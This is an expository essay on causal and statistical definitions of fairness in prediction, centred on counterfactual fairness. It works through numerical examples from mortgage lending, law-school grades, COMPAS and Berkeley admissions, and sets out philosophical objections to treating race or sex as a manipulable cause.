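# Causal and Statistical Debiasing: What Counterfactual Fairness Requires and How It Is Estimated from Network Data

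## What does it mean to remove bias from a prediction?

Debiasing a predictive model means changing the model or its training data so that its predictions no longer depend on a sensitive attribute, such as race, sex or age. Lenders and courts act on such predictions, for example about whether a borrower will repay or a released prisoner will reoffend. Researchers disagree about what "depend" should mean. A prediction is biased in the statistical sense if it is associated with the attribute in the data, and in the causal sense if the attribute helps cause it.

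Suppose a bank turns down a Black applicant for a mortgage. The applicant could make two complaints. One is that the bank approves White applicants more often than Black ones. *Counterfactual Fairness in Mortgage Lending via Matching and Randomization* (2021) reports such a gap for US home-purchase applications in 2019, when lenders approved 89.8% of non-Hispanic White applicants and 76.7% of African-American applicants. The other complaint is that the bank would have approved this same application had the applicant been White. Approval rates don't show whether this is true, because it concerns what would have happened to one person.

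*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2024) compares applicants at the same lender with the same credit score, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio. On standard purchase loans, lenders still denied Black applicants more than one and a half times as often as non-Hispanic White applicants. But the applicants may have differed in other ways. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) avoids that problem by using 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that the researchers wrote for a language model to judge. Both applications in a pair have the same income, credit score and other risk features, but one has a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. Changing only the name, however, doesn't capture any effect that race may have had on a real applicant's income and credit score before they applied.

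### Comparing groups

Let S be the sensitive attribute, with values 0 and 1 for two groups, and let X be an applicant's other features. Y is the true outcome (1 if the applicant would repay), and Ŷ is the prediction (1 if the bank approves). P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) is the share of applicants with S = 0 whom the bank approves.

Demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically independent of S:

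P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a different criterion, equalized odds, which compares only people with the same true outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1

They also defined a weaker version, equal opportunity, which requires the equation to hold only for y = 1, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group. Invented counts for 200 applicants show how a predictor can meet one criterion but not another.

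| Group | True outcome | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S = 0 | would repay | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| S = 0 | would default | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| S = 1 | would repay | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| S = 1 | would default | 50 | 10 | 20% |

Equalized odds holds because the approval rates match in every row. Demographic parity fails because the groups repay at different rates, so the bank approves 76 of 100 people in one group and 55 of 100 in the other. To reach parity at 76 approvals each, the bank could approve all 50 repayers with S = 1 and 26 of the defaulters in that group. Equalized odds would then fail, since the group's approval rates would be 100% for repayers and 52% for defaulters.

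Calibration, a third criterion, conditions on the prediction instead of the true outcome. Among people who receive the same prediction, the true outcome should be equally common in both groups. In the table, 95% of approved applicants with S = 0 repay (72 of 76), against 82% of those with S = 1 (45 of 55), so calibration fails too. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) recounts how the conflict between calibration and equalized odds became public over COMPAS, a score for the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica showed that the score violated equalized odds, and its maker, Northpointe, answered that it was calibrated. Mathematicians have since proved that no score can satisfy both criteria except in special cases, such as perfect prediction or an outcome that is independent of S.

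Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity lets a bank pick qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as the rates match. It also rules out the perfect predictor, Ŷ = Y, whenever the groups differ in Y. Loftus and colleagues object to equalized odds because Y itself can be unfair. If the police are more inclined to find parole violations among minorities, the recorded outcome reflects that bias, and a predictor can satisfy equalized odds while reproducing it.

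### Leaving the attribute out

A simpler idea is to withhold S from the model. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define fairness through unawareness as the view that an algorithm is fair if it does not explicitly use the attribute. US mortgage rules are somewhat similar. Lenders must ask applicants for their race and ethnicity, as *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024) explains, but by law the decision must not depend on the answer.

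A model that never receives S can still pick up its influence from other features that carry the same information. An address can predict race, and vocabulary can reveal a good deal about upbringing. Hardt and colleagues call such features redundant encodings.

Leaving S out can even introduce a difference between groups that was not there before. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars more than other people do, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. To put numbers on it, let X measure a driver's taste for red cars and U their aggressiveness, with

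X = 2S + U

and let the accident score Y equal U. If the groups are of equal size and U has variance 1 in each, the best-fitting straight line from X alone to Y has a slope of ½. The groups differ by 2 points in X on average, so the insurer predicts accident scores 1 point higher for drivers with S = 1, although the true averages are the same. An insurer that uses S as well can compute X − 2S, which is U, and the gap disappears.

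### Why variables go together

The red-car example required knowing which variables affect which. A causal diagram shows this with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. In this example, the arrows are S → X ← U → Y.

Two variables can be associated because one causes the other, directly or through a third variable. In 1973 the University of California at Berkeley admitted about 44.3% of the men and 34.6% of the women who applied for graduate study. Individual departments admitted men and women at roughly equal rates, but more of the women had applied to the most selective departments. Loftus and colleagues draw this as the causal path gender → department → admission. Comparing applicants within a department blocks that path and removes most of the association. The path may still be unfair, since socialisation may shape which departments people apply to.

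A confounder is a common cause of two variables, and it makes them associated even if neither affects the other. In another example from Kusner and colleagues, socioeconomic conditions and policing practices influence both where people live and how likely the police are to arrest them, which is enough to make neighbourhood a predictor of arrest.

The last, less intuitive source of association is holding a collider fixed. A collider is a common effect of two variables, and holding it fixed can make independent causes associated. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, illustrate this with two fair coins and a bell that rings if at least one lands heads. The coins are independent, but once we know the bell has rung, the chance that the first coin shows heads is 2/3. If we then learn that the second coin shows heads, that chance drops to 1/2. If the second shows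 tails, the first must be heads.

Selection, the way cases enter a data set, often works like the bell. Loftus and colleagues consider police records of people stopped and searched for drugs:

Race → Selected ← H → Drugs

H stands for unrecorded circumstances that make a stop more likely and are also associated with drug possession. In this diagram, race and drug possession are unrelated in the whole population. But if officers stop members of one group on sight and members of the other only when these circumstances are present, the second group will carry drugs more often among the people stopped. An analyst cannot tell from the records whether this has happened or whether race affects drug use and selection plays no part.

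Direct effects, confounders and selection can all create an association between S and Y in the same training data. Joint balancing reweights the data until S and Y are independent, which removes the association whatever its source.

### From diagrams to equations

A structural causal model specifies how strongly, and in what form, one variable affects another, which a diagram does not show. It consists of background factors U with a probability distribution, observed variables, and one equation for each observed variable, giving its value as a function of its direct causes and some of the background factors. For example, the equation X = 2S + U describes how X comes about, so changing S changes X, but changing X by hand does not change S. Once the background factors have their values, the equations determine everything else, so a particular setting of U can represent a particular person.

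This extra structure can distinguish situations that the group criteria cannot. Hardt and colleagues constructed two lending scenarios, coding group membership S and repayment Y as −1 or 1. In the first, repayment differs between the groups, and an applicant's financial record depends only on whether they are a repayer. The most accurate score is the record plus S, which gives one group 2 points more than the other for an identical record. In the second, S affects wealth, and wealth alone determines the chance of repayment, so the most accurate score is wealth, without S.

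Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that attribute, outcome and score have the same joint distribution in both stories. In each story, scores within a group form the same mixture of two bell curves, centred on S + 1 and S − 1, and the log-odds of repayment at a score of r are 2r. Any criterion that uses only attribute, outcome and score, as demographic parity and equalized odds do, must therefore give the same result for a score that adds points for group membership and for one that measures wealth.

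### Three levels of causal question

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed this framework, sorted questions about cause into three levels, often called the ladder of causation. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates all three with an invented drug. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. With the drug, all resistant patients survive and all the others die. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors prescribe the drug mainly for a symptom that only resistant patients develop. T = 1 means that a patient takes the drug, and Y = 1 means that the patient survives.

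| Level | Question | Expression | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | How often do people who took the drug survive? | P(Y = 1 \| T = 1) | 74%, against 32% of those who did not take it |
| Intervention | How many would survive if everyone had to take it? | P(Y = 1 \| do(T = 1)) | 25%, against 40% if nobody took it |
| Counterfactual | Would an untreated patient who died have survived with it? | P(Y₁ = 1 \| T = 0, Y = 0) | about 2% |

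The expression do(T = 1) denotes an intervention in which something outside the system sets T to 1, replacing the equation that normally determines T. Y₁ is the outcome the same patient would have had if T had been 1. The first two answers lead to opposite conclusions because resistance is a confounder. Most people who take the drug were likely to live anyway.

A randomised trial could provide the second answer, but no experiment could directly provide the third, since it would have to treat patients who have already died without treatment. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes interventional questions, which typically concern future events, from counterfactual questions, which concern events that have already happened.

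Information from a lower level cannot always answer a question at a higher one. In an example adapted from Loftus and colleagues, U is 0 or 1 with equal chance in both groups. One bank approves applicants when U = 1, and another approves them when U = S. Both approve half of each group, so both satisfy demographic parity, and both would still approve half if S were assigned at random. No decision at the first bank depends on S, but every applicant at the second would have received the opposite decision with the other value of S, so everyone it refuses has the causal complaint.

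Getting from data to a higher level requires assumptions. A causal quantity is identifiable if it can, in principle, be computed from the distribution of the observed data and the stated assumptions. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues point out in *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) that more data cannot help if a quantity is not identifiable.

### Computing a counterfactual

Given a full structural causal model, the calculation takes three steps. For example, suppose a driver has S = 1 and X = 5, and the equation is again X = 2S + U. We want to know what X would have been if S had been 0.

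1. **Abduction.** Use what is known about the driver to recover the background factor. From 5 = 2 × 1 + U it follows that U = 3.
2. **Action.** Set S to 0, replacing whatever normally determines it, and leave the equation for X as it stands.
3. **Prediction.** Compute X with the new S and the recovered U: 2 × 0 + 3 = 3.

So this driver's X would have been 3. An insurer that charges $100 for each point of X would have charged $300 instead of $500. An insurer that charges by U would have charged the same either way, which is roughly what counterfactual fairness requires of a prediction. A comparison between groups would give a different answer. If U averages zero, the average driver with S = 0 has an X of 0, but this driver's X would be 3 because the calculation keeps the driver's above-average aggressiveness.

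Often the evidence is compatible with more than one value of U, and abduction then gives a probability distribution over those values. The 2% in the drug example comes from such a distribution. A quarter of all patients are resistant, but only about 2% of those who went untreated and died are, and these are exactly the patients who would have lived with the drug. According to Kaddour and colleagues, this step distinguishes the upper two levels, because an interventional calculation uses the distribution of background factors in the whole population, while a counterfactual one first updates that distribution with what happened to the individual.

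### People in networks

Network data describe people (nodes) and the ties between them (edges), such as friendships. A graph neural network starts with a list of numbers for each person, usually their features, and in each layer combines each person's numbers with a summary, such as the average, of their neighbours' numbers. After two layers the result also reflects friends of friends. Researchers call this message passing, and use the resulting representations to predict people's outcomes or missing ties. Many social networks also show homophily, the tendency of people with the same attribute to be tied to each other. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) explains that repeated message passing can then encode a person's group in their representation even when the model never receives S, and *FairProp* (2026) cites studies in which message passing amplified the bias in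 a network's ties. To see how message passing can reveal a person's group, let X = 2S + U, where U has a standard deviation of 1 and is independent from person to person, and give everyone 25 ties, 20 of them within their own group. A person's own X differs between the groups by 2 on average, or two standard deviations. The average X of their neighbours differs by only 1.2, but averaging over 25 people shrinks the standard deviation to 0.2, so the groups are now six standard deviations apart and the neighbours' average indicates a person's group far more reliably than the person's own X does.

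## What does counterfactual fairness require of a predictor?

Kusner and colleagues gave counterfactual fairness its formal definition in 2017. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and attribute s,

P(Ŷ_{S←s}(U) = y | X = x, S = s) = P(Ŷ_{S←s′}(U) = y | X = x, S = s)

for every value y that the prediction can take and every other value s′ that the attribute can take.

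The condition after the bar is the same on both sides. It describes the person as they are, and we use it to infer their background factors U, a step called abduction. The subscript S←s′ means that we set S to s′ and recompute whatever depends on it, including the prediction. The left side keeps S at its actual value and so describes the prediction the person actually gets, while the right side describes the prediction the same person would have got with the other value of S. Both sides are probabilities because the evidence may not fully determine U, or because the predictor may be random.

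The definition does not mention the true outcome Y, so it does not require accuracy. Silva (2024) points out in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that a predictor that flips a coin is counterfactually fair. Accuracy matters only when we choose the best predictor among the fair ones.

### One person in two worlds

Counterfactual fairness allows two people with the same features to get different predictions. Suppose X = S + U, and two drivers both have X = 5, but one has S = 1 and the other has S = 0. Their background factors U are then 4 and 5. A predictor that reports U gives them different predictions, yet it is counterfactually fair because neither driver's prediction would have changed with their own S. If the first driver had had S = 0, their U would still have been 4, and their X would have been 4 as well. People with the same X but different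 S therefore differ in U.

Individual fairness, an older criterion, compares different people. It requires similar predictions for similar individuals but does not define "similar". A causal model provides a definition, which can differ greatly from similarity in the recorded data. Silva discusses two law-school applicants with the same test score, one of whom has a disability that reduces the time they can study. Suppose both scored 160, but the applicant with the disability would have scored 168 without it, and the other would have scored 152 with it. A predictor that averages each applicant's two scores gives the applicant with the disability 164 and the other 156. This predictor is counterfactually fair because each applicant's pair of scores is the same whichever of the two they actually obtained.

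A weaker requirement would be that the distribution of predictions stays the same whichever value S is set to for the whole population. The bank in the previous section that approved applicants when U = S meets it. Kusner and colleagues reject this requirement because it allows strong discrimination against half the population if equally strong discrimination in favour of the other half offsets it.

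### Variables that S does not cause

The simplest way to build a fair predictor is to use only variables that S does not affect. In a causal diagram, these are the non-descendants of S, the variables that cannot be reached from S by following the arrows. The proof that this works follows the three steps of a counterfactual calculation. Let W be a non-descendant of S.

1. Abduction uses the same evidence on both sides of the definition, so it gives the same distribution for U.
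2. Action replaces the equation for S and leaves all the others alone.
3. Prediction computes W from equations in which S plays no part at any stage, so each value of U gives the same W in both worlds.

Any function of non-descendants of S has the same distribution in the actual and counterfactual worlds, as the definition requires. The background factors U are also non-descendants of S, so a predictor may use them if the analyst can infer them.

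The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary. A predictor can use a variable that S affects and still be fair if the effects of S on the prediction cancel. For example, if X = S + U, the predictor X − S is fair because raising S by one also raises X by one, leaving the difference unchanged. There is no reason to expect this cancellation for an arbitrary function of X.

The lemma also permits the use of variables that cause S, which has led to a dispute. Suppose a bank's list of sensitive attributes includes the applicant's race but not the race of the applicant's mother. Changing the applicant's race in the model does not change the mother's race, so a predictor that uses the mother's race satisfies counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues attribute this problem to the list, which they write should typically be expected to include the causes of its own members. Fawkes, Evans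 and Sejdinovic (2022) took this to be an explicit requirement of counterfactual fairness. Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, replies that it was "never a fundamental property" and accepts the blame for a confusing paragraph that grew out of a discussion with reviewers.

Silva is right about the wording of the definition, which takes the list of protected attributes as given. But the example of the mother's race shows how much the definition's requirements depend on that list. Loftus and colleagues argue similarly against researchers who count an association through a cause of S as a separate, "spurious" kind of discrimination. They say that if using that cause seems unfair, it should be added to the protected attributes.

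### The red car with numbers

The red-car example shows cancellation at work. Code the two groups as S = −1 and S = 1, in equal numbers, so that S has variance 1. Let U also have variance 1 and be independent of S, and let

X = S + U and Y = U

Least-squares regression of Y on X alone has the slope Cov(X, Y) / Var(X) = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. The prediction is therefore

Ŷ = 0.5X = 0.5S + 0.5U

which moves by 0.5 for each unit of S. A driver with S = 1 and U = 1 has X = 2 and a prediction of 1. With S = −1 the same driver would have had X = 0 and a prediction of 0.

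Now regress Y on both variables, with coefficient a for X and b for S. The least-squares conditions are

2a + b = 1 and a + b = 0

so a = 1 and b = −1. The prediction is X − S, which equals U, and our driver gets a prediction of 1 in either world. Kusner and colleagues prove the general linear version of this result.

Including S in the regression does not always make the prediction fair. Kusner and colleagues also consider a university that wants to predict students' success after graduation. Talent U affects both a student's academic record X and their later success Y, but so does gender discrimination. If X = S + U as before and Y = U + S, regression on X and S gives Ŷ = X. This predicts Y perfectly, but it changes by one unit for each unit of S. The best fair prediction is U, which is wrong by one unit for every student. Ordinary regression was fair in the red-car case only because S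 had no effect on accidents.

### Learning a fair predictor

In most applications U is unknown and the analyst has to estimate it. FairLearning, the learning algorithm of Kusner and colleagues, starts with a causal model already specified and fitted, and training data on S, X and Y.

1. For each person in the training data, draw several values of U from its distribution given that person's x and s.
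2. Replace the person's row with one copy for each draw, adding the drawn U.
3. Fit a predictor of Y, such as a regression or a neural network, that takes as inputs only U and the features that S does not affect.
4. For a new person, draw values of U given their x and s, and report the average prediction over the draws.

S and its descendants are used only as evidence about U. The lemma guarantees fairness for a prediction made from U itself, but not for the average reported in step 4, which depends on the person's observed features. If those features don't determine U, the person's counterfactual features could have led to a different estimate of U and so to a different average.

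How much the predictor can use depends on how much the analyst is willing to assume. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels.

- **Level 1** uses only observed features that S does not affect. The analyst needs to know roughly what comes before what, and nothing else, but for attributes like race and sex there may be few such features or none.
- **Level 2** adds unobserved background variables, chosen from knowledge of the field, that influence the observed features with some randomness.
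- **Level 3** makes the model deterministic. For example, each feature may equal a function of its causes plus an error term, which the analyst can compute exactly and pass to the predictor.

The researchers tried this on a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They predicted each student's average first-year grade from race, sex, entrance exam (LSAT) score and earlier grade-point average (GPA). They believed that race and sex influenced every score, which left nothing to use at Level 1. At Level 2 they assumed that each student has unobserved knowledge K, independent of race and sex, which affects GPA, LSAT and first-year grades. At Level 3 they predicted GPA and LSAT from race and sex alone and kept the residuals, the part of each score that race and sex did not predict. They trained each model on 80% of the students and measured the root-mean-square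 error, roughly the typical size of an error, on the rest.

| Model | Inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | race, sex, GPA, LSAT | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair K (Level 2) | estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair Add (Level 3) | residuals of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |

Fair Add's error is about 5% higher than the full model's and less than 3% higher than the unaware model's. Some of this difference is intended, because the researchers measured error against actual first-year grades, which they believed race and sex had also influenced. A predictor that leaves out that influence is bound to score worse.

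Kusner and colleagues checked the two ordinary models for unfairness by treating the fitted Level 2 model as the truth. They generated scores for students with their actual race and sex, generated them again with a different race or sex, and compared the predictions. The full model's predictions shifted with every change of race but hardly at all with sex, which had very little effect on GPA and LSAT in the Level 2 model. The unaware model's predictions followed a similar pattern but shifted less. The ordinary models are therefore unfair if the Level 2 model is right, but this check can't show that it is. Kusner and colleagues warn that infinitely many sets of structural equations fit the same data, even data from experiments.

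### Allowing some routes

Counterfactual fairness requires removing every influence of S on the prediction, including those many people would accept. In the Berkeley case, for example, a counterfactually fair predictor could not use an applicant's choice of department without adjusting it for the influence of S. Path-specific versions of the criterion allow S to affect the prediction along some causal paths and block its effect along others.

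*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) describes two starting points. A sceptic treats every route from S to the prediction as suspect unless it passes through a "resolving" variable, one that S influences in a way we accept. Department choice might be such a variable. Someone with the "benevolent" viewpoint accepts every route except those through a proxy that ought not to matter, such as a person's name. They disagree about routes that nobody has yet considered, which only the sceptic forbids.

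Their method for proxies uses the same kind of cancellation as the red-car example. Let Z be the proxy, let X = αS + βZ + N, where N is noise, and let the prediction be a weighted sum of Z and X. An intervention that raises Z by one unit changes the prediction by Z's own weight plus β times the weight on X. Choosing the weight on Z to make this total zero gives a prediction proportional to X − βZ. S can still affect the prediction through α, which the benevolent viewpoint allows. This criterion concerns interventions on the proxy, so the analyst need not say how a particular person would have fared with another race, but it guarantees nothing for the individual.

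*Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) defines discrimination as an effect of S along disallowed routes. It cites a US appeals court's statement that the central question in an employment case was whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same". In causal terms, this means changing S on the direct route to the decision while keeping an applicant's qualifications M as they were under the actual S. For a woman (S = 0), the relevant outcome is Y(1, M(0)), the decision on a man with the qualifications she has as a woman.

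Their method fits the model that best explains the data among those in which the average disallowed effect lies within a chosen range. They applied it to the COMPAS data on Black and White defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would reoffend. As an illustration, they allowed race to act through prior convictions and disallowed its direct effect. In the unconstrained model, changing race from White to Black along the direct route multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3. Holding that factor between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered accuracy only slightly, from 67.8% to 66.4%, whereas leaving race out lowered it to 64.0%. The result depends on accepting prior convictions as a fair route, and anyone who thinks that police pursue Black suspects more readily would reject that assumption.

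Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, object that this approach wastes information. To predict for a new person, Nabi and Shpitser average over all the variables that S affects along disallowed routes, and so ignore what that person's own record contains. Chiappa and Gillam correct the record instead. An example adapted from Loftus and colleagues shows how this works. Suppose that gender S affects an applicant's choice of department D, which we allow, and also directly affects their funding F, which we do not:

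D = S + U₁ and F = D − 2S + U₂

An applicant with S = 1 has D = 3 and F = 4, so U₁ = 2 and U₂ = 3. We set S to 0 only in the equation for F and leave D at 3. The corrected funding is 3 + 3 = 6, and a predictor may use D = 3 and F = 6. If we disallowed the route through department as well, D would become 2 and F would become 5. Both corrections keep this applicant's own values of U₁ and U₂, but they rely on the equations being right.

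Whether a predictor is fair now depends on which routes someone has declared fair, and data cannot settle that. Nabi and Shpitser call it a "domain specific issue". They say a test of physical strength may be a fair route from gender to a hiring decision in construction, but not in accounting. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) likewise leaves the choice to ethical standards and context. Researchers disagree even about Berkeley. Chiappa and Gillam consider the effect of gender through department choice not unfair, while Loftus and colleagues call this a judgement call. None of these papers names a body that should decide. Courts and legislatures already rule on some routes. For the rest, anyone who builds a predictor with this method must at least write the judgement down where others can dispute it.

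### What fairness costs in accuracy

In *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) derive the smallest loss of accuracy possible under full counterfactual fairness. They assume that S has two values and is independent of U, and that X and S together determine U exactly. Each person then has a single counterfactual version, and a fair predictor must give the same prediction for the person and that version.

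The best fair predictor turns out to be a weighted average. Take the most accurate predictor available, fair or not, and apply it once to the person and once to their counterfactual self. Then weight each result by the share of the population with that value of S. Suppose that 60% of loan applicants have S = 1, and that the accurate predictor gives an applicant with S = 1 an 80% chance of repaying and would have given the same applicant 50% with S = 0. The fair prediction is

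0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.68

An applicant with S = 0 and the same U also gets 0.68, because each group's weight stays the same whether that group is the applicant's actual or counterfactual one. The average is optimal because a fair predictor can depend only on U, and the best prediction from U alone is the mean of Y over both groups at that U.

For squared error, the extra loss compared with the most accurate predictor is

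P(S = 0) × P(S = 1) × the average over U of (E[Y | U, S = 1] − E[Y | U, S = 0])²

If the gap were 0.3 for every applicant, as in the example, the extra loss would be 0.24 × 0.09, or about 0.022. In the red-car case the gap is zero, so fairness adds no loss. The extra loss depends entirely on how much S matters for the outcome once U is known, so a better algorithm cannot reduce it.

An analyst can also apply the formula to any trained predictor by adding a model that generates counterfactual features, then averaging the predictions from the actual and generated features. If the generated features are correct, the result is perfectly fair, even if the predictor is inaccurate. Zhou and colleagues show that if the generated features are wrong by at most ε, and a one-unit change in the features moves the prediction by at most L, the predictions in the two worlds differ by at most Lε on average.

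### Predictions and decisions

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) raise a more serious objection in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*. They consider a college with a limited number of places, where all the decision makers want more graduates but value racial diversity to different degrees, or not at all. They prove that for almost every distribution of applicants, if an admissions policy satisfies counterfactual or path-specific fairness, there is another policy within that limit that all these decision makers would prefer. In their simulation of 100,000 applicants, the alternative gives the college more graduates and a more diverse class. Some applicants would still do better under the fair policy.

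In the simulation, the best counterfactually fair policy is a lottery that ignores test scores. Suppose the college sees only race and a test score, and any applicant might have had any score if their race had been different. Take the applicant with the highest chance of admission, say 80%. Fairness requires that their chance would also have been 80% on average over the scores they might have had in the other group. Since nobody's chance exceeds 80%, everyone in the other group must have exactly 80%. By the same reasoning, so must everyone in the first group. The college must then lower this shared chance until it has enough places.

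The argument fails if changing race would shift every applicant's score by the same fixed amount, as in the red-car equation X = S + U. A college could then set the two groups' admission thresholds apart by that amount and still satisfy the criterion. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such a uniform shift would be rare in practice. Their result therefore matters most for Level 2 models, in which a counterfactual score is partly random, and it suggests that using test scores at all requires the strong assumptions of Level 3.

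Silva does not discuss this theorem, but makes a relevant distinction between predictions and decisions. A college can predict each applicant's first-year grades separately, but its offers depend on one another because places are limited. In Silva's account, counterfactual fairness only determines what information a prediction may use. The college can then combine the predictions with other aims, such as a minimum intake from a particular background. Silva writes that anyone who expects the criterion by itself to deliver Pareto-optimal allocations has "seriously misunderstood it". Nilforoshan and colleagues say that they study only decisions.

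The distinction between prediction and decision answers the theorem, which constrains final decisions. But the rejected mortgage applicant complained about the bank's decision, and basing that decision on a fair prediction doesn't guarantee that it would have been the same had the applicant been White. The lottery argument also still applies when the prediction is a fixed function of race and score, since the same reasoning about the highest value applies to any such function.

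Silva thinks a different worry is better motivated. A business owner may be more likely to default because local customers are prejudiced. A counterfactually fair prediction leaves out that disadvantage, but the owner still faces it after taking the loan and may end up in debt. Silva argues that lenders and society should share the cost of such failures, for instance through public or charitable funds or tax incentives for banks, so that it does not fall mainly on the borrower.

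## Does it make sense to ask how someone would fare with another race or sex?

The calculations so far have set S to a new value. Some statisticians, philosophers and legal scholars argue that this is not an ordinary step when S is race or sex, because nobody can say clearly what the change would consist of.

Invented numbers for the mortgage applicant show the difficulty. Let S = 1 for Black applicants and S = 0 for White ones. N rates the neighbourhood and schools a person grew up with, X is their credit score, and P is 1 if the loan officer takes them to be Black. Normally P equals S. The other equations are

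N = 8 − 4S + U₁

X = 600 + 10N + U₂

Ŷ = X − 15P

where Ŷ is the score the bank uses, and U₁ and U₂ average zero in both groups. The applicant has S = 1, N = 5 and X = 680, so U₁ = 1, U₂ = 30 and the bank's score is 665. With S = 0, N would have been 9, the credit score 720 and the bank's score also 720.

So "the same person with another race" grew up on a different street, went to different schools and has a different credit record. The calculation holds fixed only that the applicant grew up one point above their group's average and that their credit score is 30 points higher than that upbringing predicts.

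### Causes that nobody can manipulate

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) traces the oldest objection to the statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin, whose slogan was "No causation without manipulation". They define a causal effect as the difference between the same unit's outcomes with and without a treatment, such as a patient's outcomes with and without a drug. Holland argued in 1986 that an attribute cannot be a cause in this sense, because a person whose race changed, for example, would no longer be the same unit.

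Timing is a second difficulty, because a person has a race from birth and their later schooling and credit record may be among its effects. An analyst who compares Black and White applicants with equal credit scores can therefore remove part of the effect they wanted to measure.

But an experiment can make sense even if no one can run it. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, notes that no ethics board would let researchers force people to smoke, yet everyone understands what that experiment would be. On this view, whether the question makes sense depends on whether race could vary independently of a person's other properties, not on whether they would remain the same individual. If changing someone's race meant changing everything about them, we could no longer tell whether race caused an outcome or was only evidence for it.

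Proponents of counterfactual fairness can largely answer Holland's objection. Loftus and colleagues say the comparison can be read as one between two hypothetical individuals with the same background factors but different values of S. The model also sets S before anything that depends on it, so changing S changes the credit record too, and the timing problem does not arise. But the criterion then depends heavily on the claim that U₁ and U₂ describe something the two individuals share.

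### When the effects are part of the attribute

Kohler-Hausmann agrees that practical impossibility is not the real problem. The objection starts from social constructivism, the view that racial categories came from historical practices such as slavery, segregation and immigration law rather than from biology. On this view, being Black in the United States consists partly in occupying a position that those practices created. Race is therefore unlike freckles, a trait that a person has first and that then produces effects. If neighbourhood and schooling are part of that position, the arrow from S to N does not connect two separate things.

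Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, direct this argument at modularity, the assumption that we can replace one equation in a causal model and leave the others unchanged. They argue that attending Sunday Mass and believing that the Pope is infallible help make Catholicism what it is, a relation they call constitutive. If a model treated these as effects of "Catholic", modularity would imply that we could make all Catholics attend Saturday services at a synagogue without changing what "Catholic" means or its other effects. A cause comes before its effect, whereas a constitutive relation holds at a single moment, as when two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom make up a water molecule.

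They apply the same reasoning to sex and the choice of department at Berkeley. They argue that part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society is that people regard mathematics as a subject for men. If that changed, the social meaning of sex would change too, and we would have no reason to expect its other effects to stay the same.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also argue that these social meanings explain why discrimination is a special kind of wrong. A model that isolates the bare trait therefore leaves out the reason for protecting it. For example, an admissions officer might reject people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but it would resemble sex discrimination only if society also steered people with attached earlobes towards certain careers and treated them as a type.

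The argument is strongest against changes to a whole category. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that an individual can lack a constitutive feature of their category. For example, a woman who rejects the Pope and has not been to Mass since she was six can still be a Catholic. Counterfactual fairness moves one applicant into another group and leaves the rest of society unchanged, so the categories can keep their meanings.

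The objection is still a problem for the individual calculation. Our model turns someone one point above the Black average for N into someone one point above the White average. But a Black family in a segregated city may have needed far more money or determination to get that point than a White family would have, so we could just as well say that the applicant's White counterpart has an N of 10 or 11. Choosing 9 assumes that a one-point advantage reflects the same thing in both groups.

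Courts face a similar choice when they ask whether people were "similarly situated" apart from race. Kohler-Hausmann, who submitted an expert report in the case, describes a federal judge's ruling on 18 robbery stings in New York in which none of the 95 defendants was White. The judge refused the defendants access to the government's evidence on how it chose its targets, partly because they could not identify a White person with a comparable record whom agents had left alone after that person told an informant about robbing drug dealers. The more characteristics a court insists on matching, the harder it is to find a comparison. Kohler-Hausmann argues that only a moral view of which differences are fair grounds for a decision can determine where the matching should stop.

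### Which other world?

Philosophers often evaluate a counterfactual by looking at the possible worlds most similar to ours in which its "if" clause is true. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) apply this method to the claim "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission." In one possible world, Nora has the same school record but a different ethnicity. In another, she has also had the upbringing that usually goes with that ethnicity, and a different record. The college might admit her in only one of these worlds. Judea Pearl answers that people judge which worlds are similar by using a shared mental model of how the world works. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that people in different social positions form different models.

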